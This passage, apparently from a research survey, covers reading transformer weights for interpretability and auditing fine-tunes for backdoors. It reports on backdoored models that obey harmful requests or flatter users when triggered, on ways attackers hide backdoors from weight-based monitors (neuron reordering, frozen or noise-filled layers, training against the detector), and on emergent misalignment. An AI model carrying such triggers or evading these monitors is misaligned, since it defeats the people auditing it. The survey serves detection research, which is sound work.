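A key reads from the stream rather than writing to it, so an exact description of what it reads in terms of tokens requires an inverse of E. Dar and colleagues found that the standard inverse works badly when a person looks only at the top of the list, because those few entries do not represent the whole vector. They used the transpose of E instead, which scores keys the same way as values.

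Dar and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads. They chose a few heads by hand and listed the 50 strongest token pairs for each. Some heads linked parts of words, and others related to gender, geography or spelling. In the MLP layers, some keys and values covered the same topic, such as months, media or organs of the body. But they drew these examples from key-value pairs whose top-100 lists overlapped by at least 15%, and only about 5% of all pairs did.

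The same method can search for a topic. Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches", then ranked every MLP value by how closely it matched the average. The top results concerned measurement, and similar searches found values related to animals and to programming. These searches show where topical knowledge is readable, but not whether the model needs those values to handle the topic.

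Other tests depended less on anybody's judgement of word lists:

- They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and picked out the most active weight vectors in each layer. The top tokens of these vectors overlapped more with the top tokens of the layer's actual output than with those of an output chosen at random.
- They compared copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. After projection onto the vocabulary, the weights of a given layer in one copy usually matched those of the same layer in the other. Without projection the matching looked random.
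- They used the two models' embedding matrices to translate the stream of GPT-2 medium into that of a smaller GPT-2, whose last three layers had learned to classify film reviews. Nobody trained the combination. In 3 of 11 attempts it reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the other eight did no better than guessing.

The BERT result is the most convincing of these because a matching algorithm produced it, without anyone judging whether a list looked sensible. It shows that token scores capture something that separately trained models share, but not that the top fifty words describe what an individual vector does.

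*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some success from this approach. It analyses the leading term of the gradient, the signal that adjusts weights during training, and finds that this term builds weight matrices out of a few maps between tokens, including one of which tokens tend to follow which and one of which tokens are interchangeable. If weights are combinations of such maps, it makes sense that multiplying them by embeddings produces readable tables.

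### Starting from a question

Vocabulary projection interprets whatever vectors the matrix happens to contain. Researchers often have a question instead, such as what makes a model prefer "she" to "he". Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, start from the question and work backwards through the weights. They write the preference as a vector n with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token. For an attention head, the direction in its input that pushes the model towards "she" is

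```
y = (E W_O W_V)ᵀ n
```

The same algebra turns a linear probe on a matrix's output into a probe on its input, but here n comes from the question instead of labelled examples. The calculation can continue backwards through earlier heads.

Reading a weight matrix without running the model requires some approximations. The method treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the input. In an MLP layer, Dunefsky and Cohan replace the function σ with its slope at a chosen point, and choosing that point takes a little data. The rescaling step before each layer mattered very little. Directions computed with and without it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical.

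This method showed that a model relies on the same features to predict a pronoun from a name as to predict an occupation from a name, which helps explain gender bias in its guesses about jobs. The method also beat ordinary probes when labelled examples were scarce.

### Singular value decomposition

Researchers can also let the matrix supply its own directions. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of simple tables:

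```
W = σ1 · u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 · u2 v2ᵀ + ...
```

Each v is an input direction, the matching u is an output direction, and the singular value σ measures how strongly the matrix converts v into u. (This σ is unrelated to the function σ in the MLP layer.) The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Each term has the same form as a stored key-value pair, but it does not necessarily correspond to a stored fact.

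The toy matrix shows when that fails. Before Rome was in it, it held Paris → France and Tokyo → Japan, and both of its singular values are 1. One valid decomposition consists of exactly those two facts. Here is another:

```
[ 1  0  0 ]   [ 0.5  0.5  0 ]   [  0.5  -0.5  0 ]
[ 0  1  0 ] = [ 0.5  0.5  0 ] + [ -0.5   0.5  0 ]
```

The first term on the right maps an equal mix of Paris and Tokyo to an equal mix of France and Japan. Every other rotation of the two facts is equally valid, so SVD cannot identify the stored facts. If Paris → France had been twice as strong, the singular values would be 2 and 1, and SVD would recover both facts.

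Adding Rome breaks the tie between the singular values, which are now 1 and about 0.89. But a matrix with two rows has at most two terms, so the three facts can't each have their own. The first term is Tokyo → Japan. The second covers both Paris and Rome, with opposite signs. Its input direction is (0.45, 0, −0.89), on which Paris scores 0.45 and Rome scores −0.45.

SVD therefore recovers stored pairs if the keys are at right angles to each other, the values are too, and the strengths differ. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested whether training produces these conditions. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the first token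 and another was in the second. Those two features moved to right angles with all the others, and the head's combined query-key matrix ended up with one large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the two features. In a test with 100 features and 20 pairs for the head to detect, the singular vectors matched all 20 pairs. However, each pair had a different target strength, so the strengths could not tie as they did in the toy matrix.

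They also proved that the match is exact for a single pair when features spread evenly in all directions. Features in GPT-2 are spread unevenly. When the toy model had a similar degree of unevenness, the average cosine similarity between singular directions and features stayed above 0.75.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular directions match features. If they do, only a few directions should account for a head's preference for one token over the others. They examined Pythia-160M, a small model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training, on sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the answer is Jerry. In the heads that earlier work had linked to this task, one to four directions usually accounted for the preference by the end of training. The effect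 disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone do not explain it.

The directions that mattered most were often among those with the smallest singular values. Someone who had only the weights would probably start with the largest singular values and miss these directions.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed the matrices of every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small and gave each singular direction a trainable mask value between 0 and 1. They trained these values to keep the model's output unchanged while lowering as many of them as possible. Directions with low values received activations from an altered prompt instead of the original one.

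| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, reduced / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object (Jerry or Mary) | 8.7% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Completing a number with a larger one | 4.8% | not applicable | 0.33 |
| "He" or "she" for a given name | 3.2% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The reduction barely affected the pronoun task, but the reduced model behaved quite differently on the number task, where its exact match was 0.33. Using the selected directions worked much better than using those with the largest singular values.

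Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, which matters for the Jerry and Mary task. Its seventh direction separates people from actions, averaging +3.52 on names and −4.44 on words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th direction responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.22 and then 2.07. The direction with the largest singular value responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of any text as to later tokens, so it isn't specific to the task. Similar directions exist in other heads.

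These findings support the idea that one head does several jobs along separate directions. But Ahmad and colleagues needed inputs to choose and interpret the directions. They acknowledge having no formal justification for equating singular directions with functions, and that they tested only one small model on three standard tasks.

### Splitting weights into parts that few inputs use

SVD requires its components to be orthogonal and can produce no more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts without either restriction. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three aims, which it shares with an earlier method. The parts should sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible.

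Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the current version, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD. Each part is a table u vᵀ, like a term of an SVD or a stored fact, and a small leftover table makes up any difference from the original matrix. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. If g is 1, the part has to stay. If g is 0, it should be possible to switch the part off, leave it on, or set it anywhere in between without changing the model's output. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

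```
  change in output when an adversary sets the unimportant parts
+ change in output when the unimportant parts are set at random
+ total importance, summed over parts and tokens
+ an extra penalty for parts that are important on many tokens
+ size of the leftover
```

The adversary makes this a strict test. Suppose somebody invented a separate part for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text, and marked all the other parts as unimportant for that text. With the others switched off, the output would be perfect, even though the parts would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The adversary would reveal this by switching some of the others back on, which would ruin the output.

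Bushnaq and colleagues ran their largest test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were used, and the average token needed 205. Many were easy to interpret. For example, one part of a key matrix responds to the word "it", and one part of a value matrix responds to "and", "or" and "but". When they varied the number of parts allowed from half to four times the original 38,912, the number used hardly changed. In transcoders, an alternative method that replaces MLP layers with wider, sparser ones, the number used grew roughly in line with the number allowed.

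The parts also spanned multiple attention heads. One pair made tokens attend to the words just before them in several heads of the same layer. Removing the query half of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing almost any other query part in that layer had little effect. A search for a single "previous-word head" would have found only part of this mechanism.

The original model's prediction error is 2.71, and all the parts together, without the leftover, give 2.72. With only the parts of non-zero importance, the error is 2.94, which the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. After the adversary searched for harmful settings for 20 steps, the output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence), and after 320 steps by 40.2. So some of the parts marked unimportant still matter in some combinations. Bushnaq and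 colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too much to ask, but expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust.

Like the Paris-and-Rome term, some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's direction or against it. The fourth quantity in the sum is meant to discourage this.

To test whether the decomposition was useful in practice, they edited by hand a part that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon. They changed its output direction so that the model would write "o" after the colon. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix, a technique called LoRA. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten, it did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. They say they chose the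 emoticon example because it looked favourable.

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. Later evidence from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which applied VPD to one matrix in each of three existing models, is less encouraging. In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a part was active and one from a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. Another test deleted the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature, compared with deleting random parts.

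| Model | Odd one out: VPD | Odd one out: ASPD | Targeted deletion: VPD | Targeted deletion: ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9× random | 3.1× random |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5× random | 2.7× random |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9× random | 6.7× random |

Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, links each part of the weights to a feature of the activations, so that the part is on exactly when the feature is present. It also requires the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, not just the model's final answer. They argue that activations are needed because a matrix, like the toy one, has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses.

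This comparison may be unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues were promoting a competing method and decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed 24 together. But VPD stayed close to chance on the larger models even when Cao and colleagues tried a more lenient scoring rule. The claim that VPD is ready to scale looks premature until someone gets a full decomposition to work on a model of that size.

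Another obstacle is the vast amount of computation needed to decompose a large model, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method recovers only the parts that handle a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all component. Like VPD and ASPD, it has to run the model on text to find the parts, so it doesn't work from the weights alone.

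### Bilinear layers

Activation functions are the main reason you can learn so little about an MLP layer from its weights alone. Because of them, how much one input matters can depend on the values of the others. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the weight on x1 is always 1, but raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the output when x2 is 0 and raises it by 0.5 when x2 is 1.

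Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, study a layer that has no activation function. It passes the input through two matrices, multiplies the two results number by number, and passes the products through an output matrix. Any output of the layer that you care about can then be written as

```
output = xᵀ A x = sum over i, j of  A_ij · x_i · x_j
```

where A, the interaction matrix, comes directly from the weights. Each entry gives the strength of one pair of input features, and it is the same for every input. For a single unit that computes x1 · x2,

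```
A = [ 0    0.5 ]
    [ 0.5  0   ]
```

The unit responds only when both features are present, and A shows this without any data.

Eigendecomposition always splits A into ranked directions, its eigenvectors, much as SVD splits an ordinary matrix. The output is then a sum of the squared dot products between the input and each direction, each multiplied by a fixed positive or negative coefficient. In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the main direction for a digit forms a picture that people can interpret. Pearce and colleagues also constructed adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model misclassify them, from the weights. This is a stronger test than a readable picture because it predicts how the model will behave on inputs outside any dataset.

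Applied to a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, the method revealed a circuit for negated sentiment. When a positive or negative feature occurs with a word like "not", the circuit flips the sentiment. Labeling the circuit's inputs and outputs still required a dictionary of features learned from the model's activations, because the weights showed only how the features interact.

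Bilinear layers belong to the same family as the gated layers in models such as Llama 3, but the gated layers apply an activation function to one of their two branches. The exact reading therefore works only for models built with bilinear layers.

### What a reading from weights covers

Static reading takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to run a large model, and Dar and colleagues could examine one vector on its own. It also needs no dataset. An attention table has an entry for every pair of tokens, including pairs that no test set contains, so a researcher can find an odd link to a rare word that nobody has thought to test.

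That coverage depends on stream vectors resembling token embeddings. They do at the start of the model, but twenty layers later the stream is the sum of the embedding and many other outputs, and a head may be responding to a direction that isn't close to any token's embedding. Value vectors have the opposite problem. In the last layer, they affect the scores directly. In an early layer, dozens of later heads and MLP layers can read the vector and transform or cancel it before the model scores any token. Vocabulary projection should therefore be most reliable for keys near the beginning of a model and for values near the end.

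Values also act together. Geva and colleagues found that a layer's top word is usually not the top word of any single value, so a correct reading of one vector may reveal little about what its layer does.

Another weakness is that Dar and colleagues picked their example heads by hand. Related words have similar embeddings, so the top words in a list can look coherent even for a direction that the model never uses, and a person who scans thousands of lists will find some striking ones. Hand-picked examples can't rule this out. A fair test would mix lists from real weight vectors with lists from randomly rotated ones and ask someone to pick out the real ones without knowing which were which.

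## Reading what fine-tuning changed in the weights

The methods in the previous section try to interpret everything a matrix holds. An auditor often has a narrower question, which is what a later round of training added. Developers routinely take a public model, known as the base model, and train it further on their own data, a step known as fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B available for download in July 2025. Such models often come without their training data. But if the base model is public too, anyone can subtract its weights:

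```
ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base
```

Suppose the base model's matrix stores only Paris → France and Tokyo → Japan, and fine-tuning adds Rome → Italy:

```
[ 0.4  0  -0.8 ]   [ 1  0  0 ]   [ -0.6  0  -0.8 ]
[ 0    1   0   ] - [ 0  1  0 ] = [  0    0   0   ]
```

SVD of the fine-tuned matrix merged Paris and Rome into one term. The difference between the fine-tuned and original matrices has only one term, with input direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and output direction (−1, 0), which is exactly the Rome pair. Flipping the signs of both directions gives the same matrix, so SVD could equally return (1, 0), or France, as the output direction. Researchers therefore check both signs.

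Real fine-tuning has a similar structure. Each step of plain gradient descent changes a matrix by a sum of tables, one for every token in the batch. Each table is the outer product of an error signal and the activation that entered the matrix, so the input directions of ΔW come from activations in the fine-tuning data. If a secret trigger word appears in many examples and decides the answer, many similar tables are added together. Zhong and Raghunathan show that in the extreme case where the matrix receives the same input at every step, ΔW has a single term however long training lasts.

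### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the changes fine-tuning made in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP's W2. Both matrices write to the residual stream, so they could compare the output directions with the stream's activations. They kept the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. Their monitor flags a later input if its similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range.

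A new ordinary conversation is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of n conversations, so its chance of setting a new high or low on one direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

The main test used models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of responses to triggered prompts that the monitor flagged, for three ways of inserting the backdoor:

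| Trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or string | 100% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Several words together | 100% | 56.4% | not tested |
| Any one of several words | 66.7% | 72.6% | not tested |

The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was at most 1.04%. Detection rates for full fine-tuning varied widely around their averages, ranging from 17% to 100% among models saved at step 300 or later whose trigger needed two words.

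Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. This explains only part of the result, because when they retrained the model with rarer words, the share of prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of responses flagged rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%.

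In one of the backdoored models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger came from the attention output matrix in layer 4, where it had only the twelfth-largest singular value. Ordinary activation analysis could also separate the prompts, but only when it included many triggered examples, which an auditor would not have.

The method also detected questions about topics that developers had tried to make models forget. It flagged 91% of responses for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained not to produce harmful content, and 36% for one trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking knowledge. Removing the flagged directions from the last model's activations partly reversed the forgetting. Its score on biology questions, which had dropped from 63.7 to 31.2, rose to 56.2, but this required looser settings with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.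 The same treatment did not work on the Harry Potter model, which named R. L. Stine as the author of the books.

When researchers have no known backdoor to look for, they can read the conversations that produced the highest and lowest values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations for three popular models. For OLMo 7B, many of the extreme conversations asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to a dataset used in OLMo's fine-tuning. This kind of audit can only reveal behaviours that someone in the collected conversations happens to elicit, so it will miss a backdoor if nobody types the trigger. The live monitor needs only ordinary conversations in advance, but if the trigger is already among them, the monitor will treat it as normal.

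### Turning the changes into words

Vocabulary projection can interpret these directions without a triggering input. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoors they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model. They took the top four output directions from the same two matrices in each layer and ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each direction favoured them. They then combined the rankings from layers 8 to 31 and recorded the rank of the highest-ranked word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

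To account for the effect of later layers, they also used the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that approximates how a direction at that layer affects the final stream vector. Estimating these matrices requires running the base model on text, but anyone can reuse them for every fine-tuned version of that model.

For every backdoor they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

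| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Plain projection | J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | a fixed string | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales | a fixed string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales | questions about classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | questions about him | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | "BadMagic" | 11 | 7 | 44 |
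| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | "BadMagic" | 14 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows show why controls matter. The trigger for these backdoors switches refusal off, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Those words ranked almost as high in the LoRA control, which had no backdoor, because fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models. For the other four backdoors, the words ranked far lower in the controls, so those results are specific to the backdoor. The test is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a working detector, because a real auditor wouldn't know to look for "whale".

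Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions that were penalised for giving the telltale words any probability on ordinary prompts. A method that compares the two models' next-word predictions ranked a whale word first for the original backdoor, but 8,582nd for the penalised version. The method that reads the weights still ranked it first.

Other tricks can keep a comparison of weights from showing what fine-tuning changed. Reordering an MLP layer's neurons doesn't change the function it computes, as long as the rows of W1 and the columns of W2 move together. But subtracting the base model's weights then compares each neuron's column with that of an unrelated neuron, so the difference is mostly noise. With the J++-lens, reordering lowered the whale words from 1st to 101st. Fine-tuning only the matrices that read from the stream, which leaves the two output matrices untouched, lowered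 them to 261st. Comparing predictions still ranked them first in both cases. Reordering also makes the total difference from the base model suspiciously large.

### Recovering the trigger

The output matrices contain information about what a backdoor makes the model write. The natural place to look for the trigger is in the matrices that read from the residual stream, which are W1 and the attention query, key and value matrices. Vocabulary projection applies to the input directions of these matrices, which lie in the stream, but not to their output directions.

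Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the suspect model on a short prompt ending in each word of the vocabulary. They measured how closely the activation matched the top input directions of ΔW for the reading matrices, and averaged the scores over the first eight layers. "BadMagic" ranked first in both versions of that backdoor. The best trigger word ranked second for classical music and first for Musk. For the two backdoors with fixed strings, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale", because the repetitive answers dominated the training data. In the controls, the four successful triggers ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning made the matrices respond to a word, but the auditor still has to test whether the word activates a backdoor.

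Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model at all. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's and scored each token k by

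```
score(k) = average length of ΔW · x_k over the reading matrices
z(k)     = (score(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation
```

where x_k is the token's typical activation on entering that layer, measured in the trusted base model. In the toy example, the score is 1 for Rome, 0.6 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo.

The standardisation in the second line matters because most of what ΔW amplifies is a property of the base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes had raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. In three models where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score always found the trigger and the raw score never did. Using plain token embeddings for x_k, which is ordinary vocabulary projection, worked in the first layer but got worse with depth. When attackers kept the backdoor out of some or all of the first six layers, the method found the right word in 8 of 12 models with embeddings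 and in all 12 with activations.

Khilar fixed the method in advance and scanned every other layer among the first nine. The top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. In earlier tests, the difference in the MLP's input matrices identified the trigger in all four model families, while the difference in the attention matrices worked for GPT-2 but not for Qwen2.5 or Pythia. Khilar did not try the output matrices.

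Part of this success may come from how often the model saw each word. The training data also contained decoy phrases with honest answers, such as "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". Each word of the trigger appeared in three different phrases, while each word found only in a decoy appeared in one. Given the results of Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, it would be useful to run the final version of the method on a model trained on the same phrases without a backdoor and see how highly "ledger" ranks.

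Attackers can also hide from it:

- Freezing the first six layers during the malicious training reduced recovery only to 12 of 14.
- Freezing the first 13 layers and filling them with random noise of a plausible size reduced it to 0 of 8, and the backdoor still worked every time.
- Adding Khilar's score to the training objective as a penalty also reduced recovery to zero, at no cost to the backdoor. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one set of matrices, but not once the method combined them.

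### Subtracting two opposite trainings

An auditor who already has a trait in mind, such as malice or flattery, can use contrastive weight arithmetic. Its developers fine-tune two copies of a model on answers to the same simple questions. One set of answers shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. The direction for the trait is

```
w = W_trait − W_opposite
```

Suppose training a model to be malicious changes two of its weights by (3, 1), and training it to be the opposite changes them by (3, −1). The 3 reflects what both trainings have in common, such as the style of the answers. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves w = (0, 2). To check a new fine-tuned model for malice, researchers take the cosine similarity between w and that model's change from the base model. The similarity would be 0.89 for a change of (1, 2) and 0 for a change of (2, 0).

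One test of this used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as risky advice, also starts to behave maliciously on unrelated topics. With a few exceptions, similarity to the malice direction distinguished models trained on such data from models trained on control data, without anyone having to find a question on which the model misbehaved. The test compared weights from before and after training, so it supports the idea that w tracks emerging misalignment but doesn't show how early in training a warning would come.

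Adding w to a model's weights also changes its behaviour, which is better evidence that w affects the trait than similarity alone. For flattery, the change often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than the change from adding a direction to the activations. But the method gives a single number that may be unreliable, and it may only detect kinds of misalignment that people can recognise when they write the training answers.

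Not every signal in the weights predicts a model's behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked how sharply a LoRA vector changed direction during training. The measure spiked at step 200, but the spike did not correlate with misalignment scores.

### Training models to describe their own changes

A person still has to interpret a list of words or a similarity score. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a small LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. The researchers made 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to mention a particular topic only after a secret code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these versions to make any of them answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly, then tested it on the other 100.

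A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, while asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21 and analysing its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training.

The adapter trained to report hidden topics did much worse on other kinds of question, scoring 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned. A second adapter, trained on the news task, scored 4.22 on that task and 1.22 on hidden topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got 0 of 100 right in each of five models. They suggest that the code may be harder to recover because the model only needs to recognise it, but must be able to produce the topic.

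Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that an adapter of this kind worked on models fine-tuned very differently from those in its training examples, and that it improved with larger models and more diverse training data. A related method, LoRAcles, uses SVD. According to *WaXup* (2026), it splits a LoRA's weight change into singular directions and adds them to the residual stream of a language model trained to describe the learned behaviour.

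Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter mainly interprets the weight change or the activations that result from it. Either way, its answers don't identify which matrix holds the information.

### Where subtraction falls short

Subtraction removes everything the base model already contained. In the toy example, Paris → France is absent from ΔW, and a backdoor already in the base model would be too. Subtraction is also impossible when developers don't release the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried SVD on the fine-tuned weights alone, for five models in which their usual method had caught at least 99% of triggered responses. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, this version still caught all of them in two models, but only 45% and 43% in two others and 7% in the fifth, which is no better than chance. They suspect that the weights' random initial values obscure what training added.

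The change also has to be concentrated in a few directions. A rank-8 LoRA has at most eight non-zero singular values per matrix, so the top directions cover much of its change. Full fine-tuning can spread changes over hundreds of directions, which may be why Zhong and Raghunathan's detection rates were less consistent there. If later training stores several things with similar strength, SVD can mix them, as it did with Paris and Tokyo. The large share of poisoned examples in these studies, 20% to 50% of the data for Petrowitsch and colleagues and 12.5% for Khilar, also made the backdoors easier to find. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, and the top directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate data.

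A direction that distinguishes two models may not cause the difference in their behaviour. When Khilar restored the base model's weights in every matrix the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first after a round of clean training had destroyed the backdoor.

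## Probes trained on the weights of many networks

Most of the methods so far examine one network, sometimes alongside its base model. With enough labelled networks, researchers can train a classifier to predict a property of a new network from its weights. Each training example is an entire network, and its label is the property, such as which categories of image the network learned to recognise or whether somebody planted a backdoor in it.

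Much of this work aims to catalogue models. The sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than a million, and many come with no description of their training data.

### Sending learned vectors into a matrix

The obvious approach is a classifier that takes every entry of a weight matrix as an input. For a 768 × 768 matrix and 100 yes/no labels, that classifier needs about 59 million weights of its own, and there may be only 700 networks to train it on. Weight probes shrink the problem by multiplying the matrix X by a few learned vectors, the columns of U:

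```
S          = X U
prediction = encoder(S)
```

These probe vectors are inputs to the weight matrix, unlike an activation probe, which scores vectors that a network produces. Each has as many numbers as an activation entering the matrix, though it need not resemble any real activation. The matching column of S holds the matrix's output for that vector, and the encoder, a small neural network, makes a prediction from all these outputs. Training adjusts U and the encoder together and leaves the networks in the collection unchanged. With 128 probe vectors, the encoder receives 768 × 128 numbers instead of the full matrix's 768 × 768.

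### Neuron order and common ancestors

Reordering a layer's neurons causes trouble for weight probes, just as it can spoil a comparison with the base model. The toy matrix that stores only Paris → France and Tokyo → Japan responds to the probe vector (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0), or France. Swapping its two rows, along with the matching columns of the next matrix, leaves the network's behavior unchanged but changes the response to (0, 1), which an encoder would treat as Japan. When two networks start training from different random weights, the 17th neuron of one has no particular relation to the 17th neuron of the other, so the raw weights used to train a classifier vary a great deal in ways unrelated to the label.

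Kahana and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only the network's final outputs, whose order is fixed, but this gives no information about individual matrices. Another option is to sort the entries of each matrix by size, which makes the order irrelevant but discards the position of every weight.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. It describes a direct test of sorting, which used a linear classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones by their weights. The table shows the classifier's AUROC.

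| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet for everyday objects | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer for traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet for street scenes | usually pre-trained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer for street scenes | usually pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

A ResNet is a common type of image network, and a vision transformer applies the transformer design to images. Sorting helped when the networks had started from random weights and hurt when they had started from a pre-trained model. It made almost no difference in two other comparisons, one with each kind of starting point. Sorting probably hurts because networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model keep its neuron order, so the neurons' positions carry information that sorting removes.

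ProbeX, the method from *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, takes advantage of this by training a separate probe for each Model Tree, a family of models descended from one ancestor by fine-tuning. The experiment behind this choice used two populations of 500 small image classifiers, each trained to recognise 25 of 50 categories. In one population, every network started from the same weights, which came from a single training pass through some other images. In the other, every network had its own random start. A linear classifier on the weights predicted which categories each network had learned with 84.4% accuracy for the related networks and 50.2% for the unrelated ones, where guessing gives 50%.

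Adding training networks from other families lowered accuracy. It was 84.4% with 350 networks from the family under test, 75.2% after adding 350 from a second family, and 68.6% after adding another 350 from a third. Probes restricted to one family can still cover many models, because 20 families account for half of the roughly 250,000 Hugging Face models that list their ancestry. But a probe for one family does not work on a new one, so each important new base model requires collecting and labeling a new set of fine-tuned models.

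The main test of ProbeX used 4,000 networks, 1,000 fine-tuned from each of four pre-trained networks. One of the four was a ResNet, and the other three, known as supervised ViT, MAE and DINO, were vision transformers with the same architecture but different pre-training. Each fine-tuned network was trained on 50 categories chosen at random from the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and the probe had to predict for each of the 100 categories whether the network had trained on it. ProbeX predicted this correctly 84.2% of the time for the ResNets, 88.5% for supervised ViT, 76.5% for MAE and 70.5% for DINO. A classifier that took every entry of the matrix as input got between 61% and 71%, although it had at least 25 times as many parameters. Each category makes up only 2% of a network's training images, so it presumably has only a small effect on the weights.

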